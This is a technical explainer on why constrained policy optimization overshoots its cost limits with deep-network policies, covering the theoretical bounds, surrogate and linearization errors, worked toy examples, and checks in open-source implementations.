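# Why constrained policy optimization with a trust region still violates cost limits when policies are deep networks

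## How constrained policy optimization tries to respect a cost limit

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. CPO adds a second number, the cost, which counts events the designer wants to keep rare, such as a robot straying into a dangerous area. It seeks the behavior that earns the most reward while keeping the average cost under a limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented it as the first general-purpose method of its kind with "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". The guarantee rests on a theorem that bounds how far a single update can overshoot the limit. In the paper's experiments, small neural networks steered simulated robots that ran in circles or gathered objects, and the cost that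 CPO constrained settled close to its limit on every task.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite of simulated robot tasks with a separate reward and cost. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei ran CPO on the 18 tasks in the suite that carry a cost, and it failed to keep fully to the limit on virtually all of them. Lagrangian methods, a simpler family that CPO had beaten in 2017, more or less kept to it. Joshua Achiam was also an author of the 2017 paper, so a misreading of the algorithm is an unlikely explanation. Ray and colleagues attributed the failure to approximation errors, though only as what "appears to be the case", and inferred that the new tasks were harder than the old ones. Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), gives the same diagnosis. However, CPO contains several approximations,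 and neither text isolates the one that causes the failure.

### The constrained problem

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. It has sets of states and actions, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$. The networks in the 2017 experiments output the mean of a Gaussian distribution over the robot's actions, and separate learned parameters set its width.

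An ordinary agent maximizes the expected discounted return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.995$, at which a reward 200 steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one.

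A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function $C$ and a cost limit $d$. The expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ has the same form as $J(\pi)$, with $C$ in place of $R$, and the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

The formalism allows several costs, each with its own limit, but the experiments of 2017 and 2019 used only one. In the 2017 task Humanoid-Circle, for example, a simple humanoid earns reward for running around a circle of radius 10 and incurs a cost of 1 for every step more than 2.5 units from the center line. The best permitted path therefore leaves out most of the circle.

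Safety Gym also assigns a cost of 1 to each unsafe step. Its episodes (single runs of the task) last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues limited the expected episode cost, the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode, to 25. A robot that meets this limit acts unsafely on at most 2.5 percent of its steps on average. Because the limit applies only to the expected cost, a policy whose episode cost is 0 half the time and 50 the other half meets it.

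### Advantages and critics

To improve a policy, an algorithm has to know which actions were better than usual. The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected discounted return from state $s$ onward under policy $\pi$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. Their difference is the advantage,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

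Replacing reward with cost in the same definitions gives $V_C^{\pi}$, $Q_C^{\pi}$ and the cost advantage $A_C^{\pi}$, which is how much more future cost an action leads to than the policy's average action in that state.

For a neural-network policy in a large environment, nobody can compute these functions exactly. CPO implementations therefore train two more networks, called critics: the reward critic predicts $V^{\pi}$ and the cost critic predicts $V_C^{\pi}$. A technique called generalized advantage estimation then combines a critic's predictions with the costs the agent actually incurred. For each step it computes a one-step prediction error and adds up the errors that follow, with shrinking weights:

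$$\delta_t = C_t + \gamma V_C(s_{t+1}) - V_C(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_{C,t} = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses one observed cost and relies on the critic for everything after it, so any bias in the critic also biases the estimate. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's later predictions cancel, and the estimate becomes the observed discounted cost minus the critic's prediction for the current state. This estimate is much noisier.

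Achiam and colleagues found that setting $\lambda = 1$ for the cost advantages on the quadruped and the humanoid led to large overestimates of the cost gradient, and CPO then took unsafe steps. They tried 0.5, 0.92 and 1 and chose 0.5 for those robots, though 0.92 worked nearly as well. For the reward advantages they used 0.95. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a prediction error ten steps ahead has a weight below one thousandth, so nearly all the information about distant costs comes from the cost critic.

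### The CPO update

CPO changes the policy in small steps, and measures their size with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \| \pi_k)[s] = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $\pi$ is a candidate to replace it. The trust region is the set of policies whose KL divergence from $\pi_k$, averaged over the states that $\pi_k$ visits, is at most a radius $\delta$. The 2017 experiments used $\delta = 0.01$. If a policy draws a single action from a normal distribution, this radius lets the mean shift by about 14 percent of the standard deviation. Because the radius applies to an average, the shift can be far larger in some states if it is smaller in others.

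Within this region CPO looks for the policy with the best predicted reward whose predicted cost meets the limit. Achiam and colleagues write the update, for one cost, as

$$\begin{aligned} \pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \;\; & \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\, a \sim \pi}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \\ \text{s.t.} \;\; & J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\, a \sim \pi}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \le d, \\ & \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \| \pi_k) \le \delta, \end{aligned}$$

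where $s \sim \pi_k$ means states in proportion to how often the current policy visits them, with later visits counting for less. The left side of the cost constraint is the surrogate cost. It starts from the cost of the current policy and adds the cost advantages of the actions that the new policy would take. If the states came from the new policy, the expression would equal the new policy's true cost. CPO has data only from the old policy, and uses the old states instead.

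A neural network has too many parameters for a direct solution, so CPO solves a simplified version. Write $g$ for the gradient of the reward objective with respect to the parameters, $b$ for the gradient of the surrogate cost, and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence. The constraint gap is $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$, which is positive when the current policy exceeds the limit. The approximate problem is

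$$\begin{aligned} \theta_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\theta} \;\; & g^T(\theta - \theta_k) \\ \text{s.t.} \;\; & c + b^T(\theta - \theta_k) \le 0, \\ & \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_k)^T H (\theta - \theta_k) \le \delta. \end{aligned}$$

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) replaces the reward objective and the surrogate cost with linear functions of the policy parameters. It also approximates the KL divergence with a quadratic function whose Hessian is $H$. The trust region then becomes an ellipsoid, and the cost limit becomes a flat boundary that may cut through it. With a single cost, this problem has a closed-form solution that depends on $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$, where $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of the reward objective and the surrogate cost. The humanoid's policy network in 2017 had about 9,000 parameters, so the full matrix $H$ would have had about 81 million entries. CPO avoids inverting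 $H$ by approximating the two products iteratively with the conjugate gradient method.

### One training iteration

The order of operations is easiest to follow in working code. The open-source library OmniSafe (2023) contains a widely available version of CPO, which goes through these steps:

1. The agent runs the current policy and records a batch of data. Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 steps per batch for their two simpler robots, which is 30 episodes, and 60,000 for the four-legged one.
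2. The cost critic and the reward critic score the recorded states, and generalized advantage estimation turns the scores into cost advantages and reward advantages.
3. The code averages recent episode costs and subtracts the limit, which gives the constraint gap $c$. OmniSafe sets a window length of 50 for this average.
4. From the advantages the code computes the gradients $g$ and $b$, and from the policy's action probabilities it builds products with $H$.
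5. It solves the small problem above for a proposed change of parameters. If no policy within reach appears to meet the limit, it proposes a recovery step, which lowers the predicted cost and ignores reward.
6. A line search tries the proposed change at full size and shrinks it until it passes a list of acceptance tests. If every attempt fails, the policy stays as it was.
7. The code refits both critics to the batch by minimizing the mean squared error of their predictions.

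OmniSafe updates the policy before the critics, and its walkthrough, *Constrained Policy Optimization*, gives the same order. The advantages used in each policy step therefore come from critics last trained on data from earlier policies.

The choice in step 5 depends on how far one update can move the cost. Inside the ellipsoid, the largest reduction that the linearized surrogate cost allows is $\sqrt{2\delta\, b^T H^{-1} b}$. If the current policy is under the limit by more than this amount, no step in the region could reach the limit, and CPO takes an ordinary trust-region step for reward alone. If the gap is smaller than this amount in either direction, the boundary cuts through the region and CPO picks the best-reward point on the permitted side, which can mean going back under the limit and gaining reward in the same step. If the policy is over the limit by more than this amount, CPO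 takes the recovery step

$$\theta = \theta_k - \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^T H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b,$$

which goes to the edge of the trust region in the direction of the steepest predicted fall in cost. An error in the length of $b$ can thus put CPO in the wrong case altogether. If $b$ is too long, CPO overrates how much cost it can remove in one step, and goes on pursuing reward at a point where it should be recovering.

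### The Lagrangian alternative

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* divides safe-learning methods that train on the current policy's data into Lagrangian methods and convex-optimization methods such as CPO.

 The 2024 paper describes the Lagrangian group as alternating between two problems, one for the policy and one for a penalty weight. The policy maximizes reward minus the weight times the cost. The weight, $\nu$, follows its own rule:

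$$\nu_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\; \nu_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\right).$$

The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is under it, but never drops below zero. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how fast the weight changes. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the value used for the published 2017 results, the weight rises by 0.1 per update when the policy is 10 over the limit.

The original argument for CPO was that this rule adjusts the weight too slowly. On the 2017 task Ant-Circle, the Lagrangian baseline roughly met the limit until about iteration 350, when the quadruped learned to run. Its cost then rose faster than the weight could and exceeded the limit. On the tasks with a simple point robot, a high starting weight of 1,000 kept the cost down but could badly hurt the reward.

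CPO also has a penalty weight, $\nu$. Its solution to the small problem moves the parameters along $H^{-1}(g - \nu b)$, and Achiam and colleagues gave their Lagrangian baseline the same trust region and form of step. CPO recomputes $\nu$ at every update from the current $c$, $g$, $b$ and $H$, so it can react at once when the cost jumps. The Lagrangian method instead carries its weight over from one update to the next and adds up past violations, which is why Achiam's thesis identifies the rule with integral control, a standard engineering technique.

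The 2017 argument leaves out an advantage of keeping a memory of past violations, which is that it can correct a persistent prediction error. Suppose the limit is 25 and each CPO update lands exactly where the predicted cost is 25, but the prediction is always 5 too low. The true cost after the update is 30. The next update is computed to remove the gap of 5, but the same error leaves the true cost at 30 again, and no correction builds up. A Lagrangian weight would keep rising as long as the gap stayed positive. Real errors are not this constant, but a modest bias toward underestimating cost is enough to keep CPO above its limit indefinitely.

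### Where errors can enter

The surrogate cost is one source of such a bias, because it is computed for the new policy's actions in states the old policy visited. A robot that has just learned to run faster will reach states that are absent from the batch. Linearization adds another error, since a network's behavior is approximately linear in its parameters only for very small changes. The critics' estimates of future cost can also be wrong or out of date, which causes errors in both the size and the direction of $b$. Sampling adds noise to every estimate, including the constraint gap, which may be estimated from a few dozen episodes.

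The line search is meant to catch bad steps. It recomputes the surrogate cost without the linearization, so it can reject a step whose cost the linear approximation underestimated. But it reuses the batch and cost advantages that produced the step, so it has no independent data for detecting errors in the states, the critics or the samples.

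## What the theorem allows, and two errors in the predicted cost

Even with perfect critics and unlimited data, CPO could still exceed its cost limit, because it linearizes the cost and evaluates it on states from the old policy, which both distort its prediction. The 2017 theorem bounds only the error from using the old policy's states, and at the settings of the 2017 experiments that bound is too loose to rule out much.

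### The worst-case bound

Achiam and colleagues give the guarantee as Proposition 2 of their paper. If an update solves the constrained problem exactly, the cost of the new policy satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \epsilon = \max_s \left| \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{k+1}}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \right|.$$

Each state has an average cost advantage over the actions that the new policy would choose there, and $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute value of this average in any state. It is zero if the policy does not change, because a policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero. Its value is unknown when CPO chooses the step, because it depends on the new policy. Because it is a maximum over all states, it can be determined by a state that the robot almost never visits.

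The proof starts from an exact identity for the difference in cost between two policies:

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi',\, a \sim \pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right].$$

The surrogate cost uses the same expression with the old policy's states. Its error is therefore the change in how often the agent visits each state, multiplied by the average cost advantage there and summed over all states. This sum is at most $\epsilon$ times the total absolute change in visit frequencies. Achiam and colleagues show that the total change is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average total variation distance between the two policies. The total variation distance is half the summed absolute difference between two sets of action probabilities. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the square root of half the KL divergence, so the trust region keeps its average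 at or below $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Multiplying the factors gives the allowance in the proposition.

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from adding up costs over a long horizon. The other comes from drift in the states the policy visits, because a small change in action probabilities can compound over the same horizon.

### How large the allowance is

With the 2017 settings, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, the allowance is about $5{,}600\,\epsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, which several earlier trust-region papers used, it is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$.

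If each unsafe step costs 1, the maximum discounted cost is $1/(1-\gamma) = 200$, for a policy that is unsafe at every step. A policy with 25 unsafe steps spread evenly over 1,000 has a discounted cost of about 5. With a limit of 5, the bound falls below the maximum of 200 only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.035. This means that in every state, the new policy's actions must add no more than about a thirtieth of one unsafe step to the expected future cost.

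The bound is also weaker than one that ignores the trust region. Visit frequencies form a probability distribution, so the total absolute difference between two sets of them cannot exceed 2, but at the 2017 settings the proof bounds it only by 28. Using 2 instead gives an allowance of $400\,\epsilon$, which is 14 times smaller and holds for any two policies. The trust region tightens the guarantee only when $\delta$ is below about 0.00005, which is 200 times smaller than the value in the experiments.

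Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, traced the problem to the discount factor. The bound goes to infinity as $\gamma$ approaches 1, yet algorithms of this family perform best with $\gamma$ close to 1. They replaced the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the state-drift term with a coefficient that measures how slowly the process forgets its starting state under the new policy. This coefficient stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1 and is small when the robot moves quickly between states. But it depends on the new policy, so CPO cannot estimate it directly from the old policy's batch.

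Benchmarks such as Safety Gym limit the undiscounted episode cost, which Proposition 2 does not cover. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) derives undiscounted bounds for language models, where an episode is one generated response. The derivation does not depend on language, so it also applies to a robot's episode cost. For an episode of 1,000 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step, the paper's bound in terms of average divergence guarantees an overshoot below 5 only if the total variation distance, summed over all 1,000 steps, stays below 0.00125. A trust-region radius of 0.01 permits a total variation distance of about 0.07 per step.

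### What the proposition assumes

Proposition 2 holds for any class of policies, including deep networks, but CPO does not carry out the update it describes. That update requires exact averages over states and actions and an exact solution of the constrained problem. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, list three ways CPO departs from this: it samples trajectories, uses Taylor approximations for the objective and constraints, and approximates the products with $H^{-1}$ by conjugate gradients. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, object that CPO and related methods lack any theory of the gap between the real constraint and its convex approximation.

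Yang and colleagues also extended the bound to generalized advantage estimation, which practical implementations use. Their version contains a factor that grows with the number of states unless $\lambda = 0$. A robot with continuous positions and velocities has infinitely many states, so the extended bound gives no finite guarantee when $\lambda > 0$.

The proof requires only that the new policy meet the cost and KL constraints, although the proposition also assumes that it is the best policy that does. A line search that evaluated both constraints exactly would therefore restore the bound, even after a crude approximate step, but the actual line search estimates them from the batch. Recovery steps would still fall outside the guarantee, because CPO takes them when no policy in the trust region appears to meet the cost constraint.

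### The safer update that CPO gave up

Achiam and colleagues first derived an update that would keep the true cost under the limit. It adds a penalty for moving away from the current policy to the surrogate cost:

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\, a \sim \pi}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] + \beta \sqrt{\bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \| \pi_k)} \le d.$$

If $\beta$ is large enough, the left side is an upper bound on the new policy's true cost. If the first policy meets the limit, then every later policy does too, and the problem always has a solution because the policy can stay unchanged.

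*Constrained Policy Optimization* drops this update because the penalty is steep for discount factors close to 1, so its steps might be small. By the bound above, $\beta$ has to be $\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, or about $56{,}000\,\epsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.995$. Suppose the current policy's discounted cost is 1 below the limit, the step leaves the surrogate cost unchanged, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. The constraint then allows a KL divergence of at most about 0.000003, which is about 3,000 times smaller than the trust-region radius of 0.01 and would make training impractically slow.

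CPO replaces the penalty with a fixed trust-region radius. This allows steps long enough to learn from, but the surrogate cost no longer includes a margin for its error.

### The straight-line approximation

The effect of linearization is easiest to see in a problem without states. At each step an agent draws one number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 0.2, and incurs a cost of 1 if the number exceeds 1. At $\mu = 0.6$ the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, so the number exceeds it with probability 0.0228, or about 23 times per 1,000 steps. Suppose the reward is higher for larger numbers, so the update raises $\mu$.

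For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the KL divergence is $(\Delta\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$. A radius of 0.01 therefore lets the mean rise by up to 0.028. The slope of the cost at $\mu = 0.6$ is 0.27, so a linear approximation predicts a cost of 0.0304 after that rise, while the true cost is 0.0315. At a radius of 0.1, the mean can rise by 0.089, and the approximation predicts 0.047, while the true cost is 0.060.

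The error is about one unsafe step per 1,000 at the radius from 2017 and about 13 per 1,000 at ten times that radius. It grows roughly with the square of the step length, so a small trust region keeps it low.

When costly actions lie in the tail of the distribution, the linear approximation underestimates the cost, because the cost curve bends upward and its tangent lies below it on both sides. For example, if the update lowers $\mu$ by 0.028, the line predicts a cost of 0.0151, but the true cost is 0.0161. The approximation therefore understates the cost of a risky step and overstates the benefit of a cautious one. The bias would reverse if the agent exceeded the threshold more than half the time, but designers who set tight limits are concerned with rare events.

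A neural network adds its own curvature because the mean action is a nonlinear function of thousands of parameters. The method in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) needs a bound on this curvature, but they note that the constants are difficult to compute exactly for neural policies. They estimate the constants from recent updates and raise the estimates whenever a candidate policy breaks the bound.

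CPO's line search can catch this error. The example has no states to go out of date, so the surrogate cost that the line search recomputes equals the true cost. If the limit were 0.0304, the line search would compute a cost of 0.0315, reject the step and try a shorter one. Linearization is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of lasting violations at a radius of 0.01, provided the code applies this check without slack. Newer methods such as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also linearize their cost constraints and then use a backtracking line search, as CPO does.

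### The frozen state distribution

The line search cannot correct for changes in which states the policy visits. *Stable Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Divergence Regularization* (2020) explains that the surrogate is valid only near the current policy because it uses a one-step quantity, the action probabilities, to describe a long-horizon one, the distribution of visited states. Later methods face the same mismatch, and *FERPO* (2026) still needs a penalty term to account for it when going from a predicted gain in return to an actual one.

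A chain with two states, safe and unsafe, illustrates the size of the error. At each step, the agent moves from safe to unsafe with probability $p$ and from unsafe to safe with probability $q$. Each step in the unsafe state costs 1, so the long-run average cost per step equals the share of time the agent spends there, $u = p/(p+q)$. With $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.49$, the share is 0.02, or 20 unsafe steps per 1,000.

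Being in the unsafe state rather than the safe one adds $1/(p+q) = 2$ to the expected future cost. For a new policy with probabilities $p'$ and $q'$, the surrogate cost per step is

$$u + \frac{(1-u)(p'-p) - u\,(q'-q)}{p+q}.$$

This is linear in $p'$ and $q'$, so the example contains no linearization error. Every quantity is exact, so it contains no sampling or critic error either. The table below compares the current policy with three candidates, for a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000. Discounting at 0.995 would change the first three rows by less than one unsafe step per 1,000.

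| Policy | Entry probability | Exit probability | Predicted unsafe steps per 1,000 | True unsafe steps per 1,000 | Average KL | KL in the unsafe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.01 | 0.49 | – | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Longer stays | 0.01 | 0.365 | 25.0 | 26.7 | 0.0006 | 0.03 |
| Fewer entries, longer stays | 0.00765 | 0.25 | 25.0 | 29.7 | 0.0027 | 0.12 |
| Far fewer entries, far longer stays | 0.00459 | 0.10 | 25.0 | 43.9 | 0.0089 | 0.35 |

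All three candidates lie inside a trust region of radius 0.01, and all three have a surrogate cost equal to the limit of 25.0. The line search would recompute the same surrogate cost and accept them, although the last candidate's true cost exceeds the limit by about three quarters. The example doesn't specify a reward, and CPO would propose that candidate only if staying longer in the unsafe state increased the reward.

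The surrogate goes wrong because it counts each change in behavior as often as the old policy would have met it. The third policy in the table stays longer in the unsafe state on each visit. That change matters more the more time the agent spends there, and the agent now spends 3 percent of its time there instead of 2. When only the exit probability changes, the gap has a simple form. Let $x = (q - q')/(p+q)$ be the relative change. The true cost is

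$$\frac{u}{1-x} = u\,(1 + x + x^2 + x^3 + \cdots),$$

and the surrogate keeps only $u(1+x)$. For the policy with longer stays, $x$ is 0.25, and the missing terms add up to 1.7 unsafe steps per 1,000. *Taylor Expansion Policy Optimization* (2020) develops a general expansion of this kind, in which the usual surrogate is the first-order part. The paper establishes the expansion for policies whose action probabilities differ by less than $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ in total, which is about 0.005 at $\gamma = 0.995$. A trust region of radius 0.01 allows an average difference of up to 0.14.

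The surrogate is more accurate for changes in entry than for changes in exit. If the agent only enters the unsafe state more often, with $p' = 0.0125$ and the old exit probability, the surrogate predicts 24.9 unsafe steps, very slightly above the true value, which also rounds to 24.9. The safe state's weight hardly changes, falling from 98 percent of the agent's time before the update to 97.5 percent after it. The unsafe state's weight can double because it starts near zero, so the surrogate is least reliable for what the agent does in that state.

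The trust region gives little protection in rarely visited unsafe states because it limits only the average KL divergence over visited states. In the chain, the unsafe state has a weight of 0.02, so a divergence of 0.12 there adds only 0.0024 to the average. If a robot spends 2.5 percent of its steps in unsafe states, the rate the Safety Gym limit allows, a policy update could use the whole radius on those states and reach a divergence of 0.4 there. For a normally distributed action, that shifts the mean by 0.89 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 if the change were spread evenly over all states.

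Each new batch comes from the new policy, so CPO measures the cost and the state frequencies afresh after every update. Suppose the chain has reached 29.7 unsafe steps and CPO corrects this by raising the exit probability until the surrogate cost is back at 25. The true cost is then 25.6. Overshoots caused by using the old policy's state frequencies are therefore mostly corrected by later updates, as long as those steps are small or cautious. However, CPO's steps do not shrink by themselves. Its simplified problem maximizes a linear function, so the solution normally lies on the edge of the trust region, even late in training. An agent that keeps finding new ways to earn reward near hazards can make a new error at every update, which could keep the average cost above the limit.

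*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) gives a common description of CPO, that it guarantees constraint satisfaction in the limit of infinite samples, and attributes its overshoot in practice partly to noisy estimates of the cost advantage. But in the chain example the policy exceeds its limit even without noise. More data would remove the noise but not the error from using the old policy's states. The theory covers that error only through the allowance in Proposition 2, and the paper's bound for its own method includes a similar term.

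For the policy with 29.7 unsafe steps, $\epsilon$ is about 0.48, so Proposition 2 allows a discounted cost about 2,700 above the limit even in this small problem, where the largest possible cost is 200. Dai and Gluzman's much tighter bound, applied to the long-run average cost, caps the same policy at about 51 unsafe steps per 1,000. That is still more than twice the limit, but a designer could use it if the new policy's coefficient were available in advance.

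Detecting the error requires data from the new policy. Cao and colleagues run each candidate policy on a set of test scenarios before accepting it, which avoids the surrogate but means executing policies that may be unsafe. Classical trust-region optimization methods compare the actual change with the predicted one after each step and adjust the radius according to how well the two agree, whereas CPO keeps the radius the designer set. *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (2019) applies the classical rule to reinforcement learning, but only for reward.

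### Predicted and realized change in deep networks

Both worked examples are toy problems and show only that the errors can occur. Whether the errors are large in a deep network has to be measured. The closest measurement is in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), which examines reward rather than cost. They trained simulated robots with TRPO, the unconstrained trust-region method on which CPO builds, and with PPO, a popular simpler relative. At several points in training, they moved the policy's parameters along the update direction and along a random direction, and compared the surrogate objective with the true reward, which they estimated from a million state-action pairs per point.

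Early in training, the surrogate and the true reward agreed fairly well. Later, with the roughly 2,000 samples per update of standard implementations, the surrogate became much less predictive, and steps that raised it often lowered the true reward. With several orders of magnitude more samples, TRPO's surrogate followed the true reward much more closely, but PPO's did not, and PPO's steps still led to lower true reward.

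The TRPO result matters more for CPO because the two methods use the same trust region and form of step. Extra data would not have helped in those runs if frozen states had been the main problem, so the improvement suggests that sampling was the larger source of error, at least for reward on the simulated humanoid. CPO's batches of 30,000 to 100,000 steps fall between the two regimes that Ilyas and colleagues compared.

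The result may not carry over to cost. A running robot earns reward at nearly every step, so a modest shift in the states it visits changes the total only a little. Cost in Safety Gym comes from a few percent of the steps, and in the chain the surrogate is least accurate for such states. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent comparison for cost, although every CPO run produces the data for it. The run records the surrogate cost of each accepted policy update, and the next batch measures the actual cost.

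## What published code checks before it accepts a step

The line search is CPO's last check on a step before the agent acts on it, so the exact tests in the code determine which errors it misses. Achiam published the original implementation as a module for rllab, an older reinforcement-learning library, and Ray and colleagues used OpenAI's own code for Safety Gym in 2019. OmniSafe and FSRL, two open-source libraries for safe reinforcement learning, are more recent. A quirk in either newer library cannot explain the 2019 result, but it can affect later comparisons that use that library.

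### The solver's five cases

Before it proposes a step, OmniSafe compares the constraint gap $c$ with $\sqrt{2\delta s}$, the most that one step can change the predicted cost, where $s = b^T H^{-1} b$. The code computes

$$B = 2\delta - \frac{c^2}{s}.$$

which is positive when one step could cross the limit, and then picks one of five cases.

| Case | Condition | Predicted situation | Proposed step |
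|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $c < 0$ and $b$ almost zero | Policy under the limit, and cost barely responds to it | Reward only |
| 3 | $c < 0$, $B < 0$ | Whole trust region under the limit | Reward only |
| 2 | $c < 0$, $B \ge 0$ | Policy under the limit, part of the region over it | Best reward that meets the limit |
| 1 | $c \ge 0$, $B \ge 0$ | Policy over the limit, part of the region under it | Best reward that meets the limit |
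| 0 | $c \ge 0$, $B < 0$ | Whole trust region over the limit | Recovery step |

FSRL uses the same five cases. OmniSafe's comments do not reliably describe its code. The comment on case 1 describes a limit that does not cross the trust region, but $B \ge 0$ means that it does. The description of the line search lets the predicted cost rise by $\max(0, c)$, which would allow the largest increases for the policies that exceed the limit the most. The code correctly uses $\max(-c, 0)$.

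### The acceptance tests

When a step fails a test, the line search multiplies it by 0.8 and tries again, up to 20 times in OmniSafe and by default 10 times in FSRL. Both libraries apply three tests:

1. The average KL divergence from the current policy is at most $\delta$.
2. The predicted cost rises by at most $\max(-c, 0)$.
3. The predicted reward does not fall. This test applies only in cases 2, 3 and 4.

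Suppose the limit is 25, the policy's episode cost is 20, and all quantities are in the same units. The cost test then lets the predicted cost rise by 5, to the limit, with no margin for error. If the episode cost is 40, the test rejects any predicted rise but passes a step that leaves the predicted cost at 40. In case 1 the solver aims for the limit, but if the KL test forces the search to shrink the step, the accepted step can stop well short of the limit. Recovery steps have no reward test and can reduce reward by any amount the trust region allows.

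OmniSafe's walkthrough describes an update that guarantees both higher reward and constraint satisfaction, but the code tests only predictions of these. The tests can catch errors from linearization, from the conjugate gradient method, and from $H$, which OmniSafe can estimate from a subset of the recorded states, but they cannot catch a wrong cost advantage. If a robot happened to pass close to a hazard several times in one batch without entering it, the cost advantages may be too low for that route. The solver then shifts the policy toward the route, and the line search accepts the step because it relies on the same batch.

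If all 20 trials fail, a policy that exceeds the limit stays in place for another batch. The smallest trial is 1.4 percent of the proposed step. All 20 should rarely fail during recovery, because a small enough move along $-H^{-1}b$ lowers the cost predicted from the same batch. But they can fail when the KL divergence comes out as infinite or undefined, because the code then moves on to the next trial without shrinking the step and repeats the same failing trial until none are left.

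The KL test may also be looser than its nominal radius. OmniSafe's shared algorithm class sums the KL divergence over action dimensions and then averages over states, but the CPO file takes a plain average. If the policy's distribution returns one value per dimension, as the sum in the shared class implies, CPO's test limits the average divergence per dimension. A radius of 0.01 would then allow a total divergence of 0.02 for a robot with two action dimensions and 0.12 for Safety Gym's four-legged robot, which has 12. Linearization error grows roughly in proportion to the divergence, so for the four-legged robot it could be about 12 times larger than the stated radius suggests.

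### FSRL can keep a step that failed

FSRL's solver computes a step whose length matches the trust region, but the code then keeps only the step's direction and rescales it to a length of exactly 1 in parameter space. It tries ten lengths, from 1 down to 0.134.

If the correct step, at a KL divergence of 0.01, has a length of 0.05, even the shortest trial is 2.7 times too long. Its divergence is about 0.07, so all ten trials fail. FSRL does not restore the old parameters after a failed search, so the policy keeps the last trial even though it failed the tests. The trust-region optimizer in garage, a general reinforcement-learning toolkit, has an option to turn this behavior on or off.

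How often this happens depends on the length of the correct steps. If they are longer than 0.134, a shorter trial step will usually pass, and if they are longer than 1, FSRL's steps are shorter than CPO's should be.

### Cost per episode, cost per step

In OmniSafe, the constraint gap $c$ and the cost gradient $b$ are in different units. The adapter sums the raw, undiscounted costs of each finished episode, so $c$ is a number of unsafe steps per episode. The buffer computes one cost advantage per step, and $b$ comes from an average over those steps, with no factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ or for episode length. Normalization does not convert the units either. OmniSafe subtracts the mean from both the reward and cost advantages, but divides only the reward advantages by their standard deviation.

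In a 1,000-step episode, a rise of 0.005 in the average cost per step adds 5 to the episode cost. The solver should therefore divide $c$ by 1,000 or multiply $b$ by 1,000, but the 2023 CPO file does neither.

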